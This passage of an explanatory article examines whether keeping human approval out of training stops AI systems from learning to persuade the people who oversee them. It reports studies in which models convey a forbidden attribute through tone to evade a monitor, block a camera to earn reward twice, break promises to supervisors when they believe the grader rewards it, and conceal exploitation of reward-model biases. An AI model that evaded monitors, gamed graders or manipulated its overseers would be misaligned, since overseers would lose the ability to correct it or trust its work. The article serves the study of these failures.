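where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards from all later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that their method leaves no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The overseer doesn't have to recognize a harmful plan for this to hold, because the system has no incentive to set one up over several steps.

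In one of their experiments, a language model learned to steer a decision through framing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

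With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. The tone itself earned no reward and was useful only because it changed a later decision that did, as in the battery example. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could have without that information.

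In another version, a frozen copy of a model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was trained on one step at a time. Approval therefore has to be based on a prediction of whether the step will be useful, not on what happened afterwards. If the battery company rated the original message by whether the chosen subproblem was later solved, it would restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

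The other two experiments had similar results. When a model wrote its own tests before writing a program, ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured reward. In a grid world where an agent could block a camera and score twice, training on one step at a time stopped it from doing so. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast in the original team's released data for a neural-network agent. The agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

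Those agents received perfect approval. Heath also tried approval from a trained model, as a real developer might have to. The best version still never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect approval. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have raised the completion rate or allowed the cheating to return.

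At a decision point, MONA's effect depends on who gives the approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to manipulate its overseer within a single step, and that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. If the company used the engineer's acceptance as approval, loaded wording would raise the approval rate from 50 to 70 percent. MONA would then remove an advantage of 0.06 for loaded wording and introduce one of 0.2. The company could instead give messages at decision points no approval, but then training would neither reward persuasive wording nor improve the messages.

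MONA also limits performance, because a system can't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognize that the plan is good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. A system trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. In 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time and suggested better monitoring first.

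### Learning which questions to ask

If answers have no effect on training, a system can't learn from them which questions are worth asking. In the practice runs with a coin, a system that asks earns 0.75 on average, while one that goes straight to the film earns 0.9. Training on those runs would therefore make questions rarer, unless the company fixed in advance when the system must ask. Leaving out conversations in which the system asks a question avoids that penalty, but the system then has no evidence that a question ever helped.

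People's answers could help a developer decide which questions a system should ask. Users of Claude Code, for example, approved almost all of its permission requests, so most of those requests didn't change what it did. Their answers could show which kinds of request people reject, and the system could ask about those and drop many of the others. That would save people time. It would also make them safer, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen.

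A company can recover some of this information without rewarding the system's wording. It could send the standard message to a second engineer and record whether her answer would have changed the plan. It could then train a separate model on those records to decide when to ask, while the model that writes the messages never trains on anyone's answers. This takes up a second engineer's time. It also works only for questions that someone thought to put into a standard message, and the most useful question in a two-day run may be one nobody expected.

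## How persuasion could arise even if answers are withheld

Suppose the battery company keeps every engineer's answer from affecting any update to the system. Training then gives the system no reward for persuading an engineer. But the system may already know how to persuade people, and other parts of its training or use may encourage it to do so.

### Persuasive writing in the training text

A language model first learns to predict how texts continue, and many of those texts were written to persuade. To predict the next sentence of a grant application, it helps to know what applicants write to win over reviewers. Learning this is one way for a language model to acquire the models of humans that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives an example of how much a model can infer about a writer. A journalist gave 143 words of a colleague's recent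 article to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that had only been through this first stage of training. The model named the author, although it had never encountered the article.

The best evidence that models know how to persuade comes from experiments in which researchers asked them to. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant given only a hidden goal steered people about as well as one also given a list of psychological tactics. The first assistant had been trained further after learning from human text, so the result doesn't show how much of its skill came from that text.

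A model can know how to persuade without tending to do it. According to Understanding AI, a model has no default personality after its first stage of training, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. That role doesn't require it to write like a salesperson. But in the battery example, the starting policy already used loaded wording in 20 percent of its messages. Withholding the engineers' answers removes one pressure to raise that share, but doesn't lower it.

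### Habits carried over from other training

The battery system would probably also train on tasks that are scored automatically, such as programming and mathematics. These scores don't depend on anyone's approval, but training on them could still make persuasive wording more common. Soubki and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers can also reinforce traits that accompany them. For example, a system that writes more confidently when it is right could become more confident in general, including at decision points.

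A system could also learn a more general habit of finding out what earns a high score and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3 model. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the researchers had to distinguish the two.

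Researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then tested the models on a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

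| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's behavior thus depended far more on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. The researchers found a similar trend for coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also tested a version of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared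 with 33 for the unmodified model.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues studied versions without safety training, so their figures don't describe the o3 that people used.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a possible explanation for why such a habit would form. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

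A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose training consists of T updates, divided equally among K kinds of task. A skill that is useful for only one kind of task gets T/K updates, while a habit that carries over perfectly between tasks gets all T. If each update strengthens the narrow skill by a and the general habit by b, the general habit ends up stronger when

$$bT > \frac{aT}{K}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad K > \frac{a}{b}$$

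A narrow skill that develops 20 times as fast would win if there were 10 kinds of task and lose if there were 100. The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a more detailed model of this competition. In that model, even a habit that is very rare at the start can take over if the training is varied enough, the habit gives some advantage, and it carries over at least as well as the narrow skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, for example that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing to improve a reward-seeking approach to it.

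For this to produce persuasion, the system would also have to treat the engineer as a grader. A system that seeks reward and knows that her answer is never used in training has no reason to care about it. But a system might wrongly believe that her answer is used, or it might have learned to please whoever judges its work without considering what the judgment is for.

One experiment suggests that such habits appear mainly in situations like those where they were learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model also cheated on other graded tasks. On tasks that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, unless the researchers told it it would be graded and made the grader clearly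 visible. A decision point that looks like a test could therefore bring out behavior that an ordinary request would not.

The same article reports a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes planned pursuit of a goal from reflexes, which are things a model does without reasoning, such as opening an answer with a clickbait phrase. He suspects that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use and that elaborate cheating does not. He bases this on his own experience with recent models, not on an experiment. If he is right, the battery system is unlikely to plot against its supervisor, but it could easily keep a habit of loaded phrasing from training.

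Good habits can carry over too. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and humility about what one knows, and the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of deception, sycophancy and other behavior, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Recent models also cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a set of 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Both results are some evidence against the idea that varied training inevitably leads to a system that will do anything for approval, though neither measures whether a model presents options fairly.

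### Judges that learned from people

A proposal can't be checked automatically against a correct answer, so a company that withholds its engineers' answers from training will need another way to improve how the system writes. It could have a language model rate each message for clarity and usefulness, or simulate an engineer and train on the simulated answers. Both methods reintroduce human judgments, because the model doing the rating or simulating learned from human text and usually from human ratings. If people find a loaded phrase convincing, a model that imitates their judgments may reward it.

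In the battery example, loaded wording raises real engineers' acceptance by 20 points. If the judge reproduces only half of this increase, the loaded share would still rise from 20 to about 40 percent at a pressure of 10, compared with 65 percent if the company trained on the real answers. The judge can also have its own biases, like the grading criteria that accidentally rewarded agreement. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits systematic biases in the reward models used for RLHF and conceals this. The researchers deliberately built it to do so, so it shows that a model can learn this behavior, but not that models normally do.

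In El and Zou's sales experiment, training a model on a simulated audience's choices also made its pitches more appealing to real participants. This is the strongest evidence that persuasion learned from artificial judges works on people.

The OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, as Astral Codex Ten understands him, distinguishes between graders that check results automatically and graders that apply looser written criteria. A model can hack an automatic grader, but it can only flatter or otherwise influence the looser kind. He thinks that models correctly recognize people as more like the looser graders, so their misbehavior toward people is subtler. On this view, a company that replaces its engineers with a judge model trains the system on the kind of grader most similar to the engineers.

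The company could reduce the problem by limiting what the judge receives. For example, a separate program could convert each message to a standard form, so the judge would rate the facts and estimates without the original wording. The system's wording would then earn no reward, but training would no longer improve it either.

### Choosing which version to keep

The engineers' answers still influence the system through outer-loop selection if the company releases whichever version gets the most proposals accepted. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the general point that selection acts only on what an agent does, whatever objectives its designers gave it. Developers may not think of choosing between versions as part of training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning experiments already rely on such choices, and that researchers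 rarely analyze the consequences.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined how much difference this kind of selection can make. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it later receives, as when a news recommender changes what its users like. An incentive to cause such shifts is "hidden" if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist. The researchers tested whether adding an outer loop would lead the algorithm to act on that incentive.

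In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. It can cooperate (C) or defect, and its reward in round t is

$$R_t = \mathbb{1}[a_{t-1}=C] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[a_t=C] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where each 𝟙 is 1 if the agent cooperated in that round and 0 if it did not. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to consider only the current round, so it should learn to defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

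They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each one still trained only on its current reward. An agent that happened to cooperate was benefiting from its own earlier cooperation, so it scored well and was copied. A second test gave similar results. The system had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, and predicting one badly made the other easier to predict in the next round.

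The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles they saw used the service less. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra drift occurred only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping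 did not work well here. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the experiment shows that an outer loop can increase it but does not measure how much real users' interests would change.

The battery company could apply context swapping by rotating versions of the system among its engineers, so that no version could benefit from trust it built up earlier. This would not help with a loaded phrase, which affects the answer to the message that contains it.

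As an invented example, suppose the company has 20 versions whose use of loaded wording differs by chance, averaging 20 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It tries each on 1,000 decisions and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate. If the versions are otherwise equally good, the chosen version will use loaded wording about 25 percent of the time on average. With unlimited decisions, the figure would be 29 percent. One such choice matters little, but a company that repeats it with every release could change its model's behavior a lot, as OpenAI may have done when it picked the version of GPT-4o that users liked best. Choosing versions by how the projects turned out would avoid this, though the results might take months.

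### Adapting without any training

A system can also adapt to an engineer while its parameters stay the same, because its output depends on everything it has read so far. If she objects that the film will take too long, the system can rewrite its recommendation to emphasize speed. The same message could be a helpful answer to her concern or a second attempt to persuade her.

This can also happen across projects if the system keeps a log of its past messages and her answers. Suppose it is instructed to keep the project moving, and the log shows that she accepted seven of ten loaded recommendations and five of ten neutral ones. A system that imitates whatever worked before would start using loaded wording with her. If the company shared the log among all its engineers' systems, the wording could spread as it does in training, and developers who checked only the training data would not detect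 this.

Evidence for this is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph user profile makes models more agreeable, but they did not measure persuasion. Models also seem to keep some habits regardless of the user's preferences. According to a complaint on Astral Codex Ten, Claude keeps its clickbait style even after a user has objected to it a hundred times.

The company could have the system store what the engineer decided without storing the message that preceded the decision or how she reacted. The system's memory has to include that it is working on the film, but not which phrases got her to agree. Preventing adaptation within a single conversation is harder, since she has to be able to ask questions and get relevant answers.

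### Where withholding answers could be enough

The effect of withholding answers depends on what else could lead a system to persuade. The battery system, for example, could be a model trained from scratch on electrode simulations to predict a material's capacity from its structure, or it could be a general language model that the company has given the same research task.

| Possible source of persuasion | Model trained only on simulations | General language model |
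|---|---|---|
| Persuasive writing in the training data | None | A great deal |
| Habits from other training | No other training | Programming, conversation and much else |
| Judges that imitate people | Unnecessary, since simulations supply the score | Common for tasks without a checkable answer |
| Developers choosing between versions | Possible | Possible |
| Adapting to the person | Only if it receives records of her answers | Possible in any conversation |

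Withholding answers could be nearly enough to keep the simulation model from learning to persuade. If the company also compares versions by the accuracy of their predictions, the model has no obvious way to learn what persuades an engineer. People still have some influence because they chose which materials to simulate, but those choices reveal little about how they respond to a recommendation.

The Social Europe opinion piece *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* argues for this kind of restriction more broadly. It recommends models confined to clearly defined domains, with simple measures of success that are hard to game, rather than general language models repeatedly retrained for new tasks. But a model of this kind cannot read the literature or explain why the cracks might matter more than the film, so something else has to turn its numbers into a proposal. If a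 language model does this, most of the sources in the table apply again, while a fixed template would give the engineer less help with her decision.

Withholding answers from training removes a direct reward for persuasion, but the general language model can already persuade and still has several other reasons to do so. The company could use the language model to search the literature and write code, and a separate program to present the options. That would limit the influence of the language model's wording, though the model could still affect which options reach the program.

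### A direct test

An experiment could measure how much withholding answers from training reduces persuasion. Developers would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks for the same length of time. One copy would also train on people's answers to its queries. The other would train on shuffled answers, with each message paired with the answer to a different, randomly chosen message. Shuffling keeps the amount of training the same but removes any connection between a message's wording and the answer. The developers would need to choose in advance which version of each copy to test, to avoid outer-loop selection.

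Both copies would then write proposals for new decisions in which one option is known to be worse, but not obviously so. The researchers would randomly assign which option each copy recommends, so that neither could look less persuasive merely by recommending better options. People who took no part in the training would make the decisions, and the main measure would be how often they chose the worse option when a copy recommended it.

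This rate alone would not show that wording was responsible, because people may accept a poor recommendation simply because it is a recommendation. A neutral party who does not know which copy wrote a proposal would therefore reword half of the proposals, keeping the same facts, options and recommendation. If W is the acceptance rate for worse options in the system's own words and N is the rate after rewording, the effect of training on answers is

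$$(W_{\text{trained}} - N_{\text{trained}}) - (W_{\text{withheld}} - N_{\text{withheld}})$$

The results might look like this:

| | System's wording | Neutral wording | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Answers withheld | 38% | 33% | 5 |

In this invented case, training on answers adds 7 points. The other 5 points have other causes, and testing the starting model would show how many of them were present before training. Reliably detecting a 7-point effect would take about 1,500 independent judgments in each of the four conditions. The developers would also need to repeat the training several times to rule out a chance difference between runs.

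The researchers would also have to measure how often people accept the better option when the system recommends it, because clearer writing should help people accept good options and reject bad ones. If the system's own wording raises acceptance of both good and bad options, the system is persuading people more than informing them. Rewording can't restore a drawback that the system left out, so for some proposals the neutral party would need to write a new version from the full project records to show how much the omissions matter.

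No published study appears to have done this. Han and colleagues came close in how they trained their models, since their versions of Meta's chatbot differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions, but they did not measure whether users made worse choices. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but they compared a model before and after training and included neither a neutral rewording nor a second training run without human judgments. Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' reactions and never tested the resulting models on people. Collecting roughly 6,000 judgments should be feasible, since the political persuasion studies were far larger. Training the models is probably harder, because it requires a company with enough real decision points to supply the answers.
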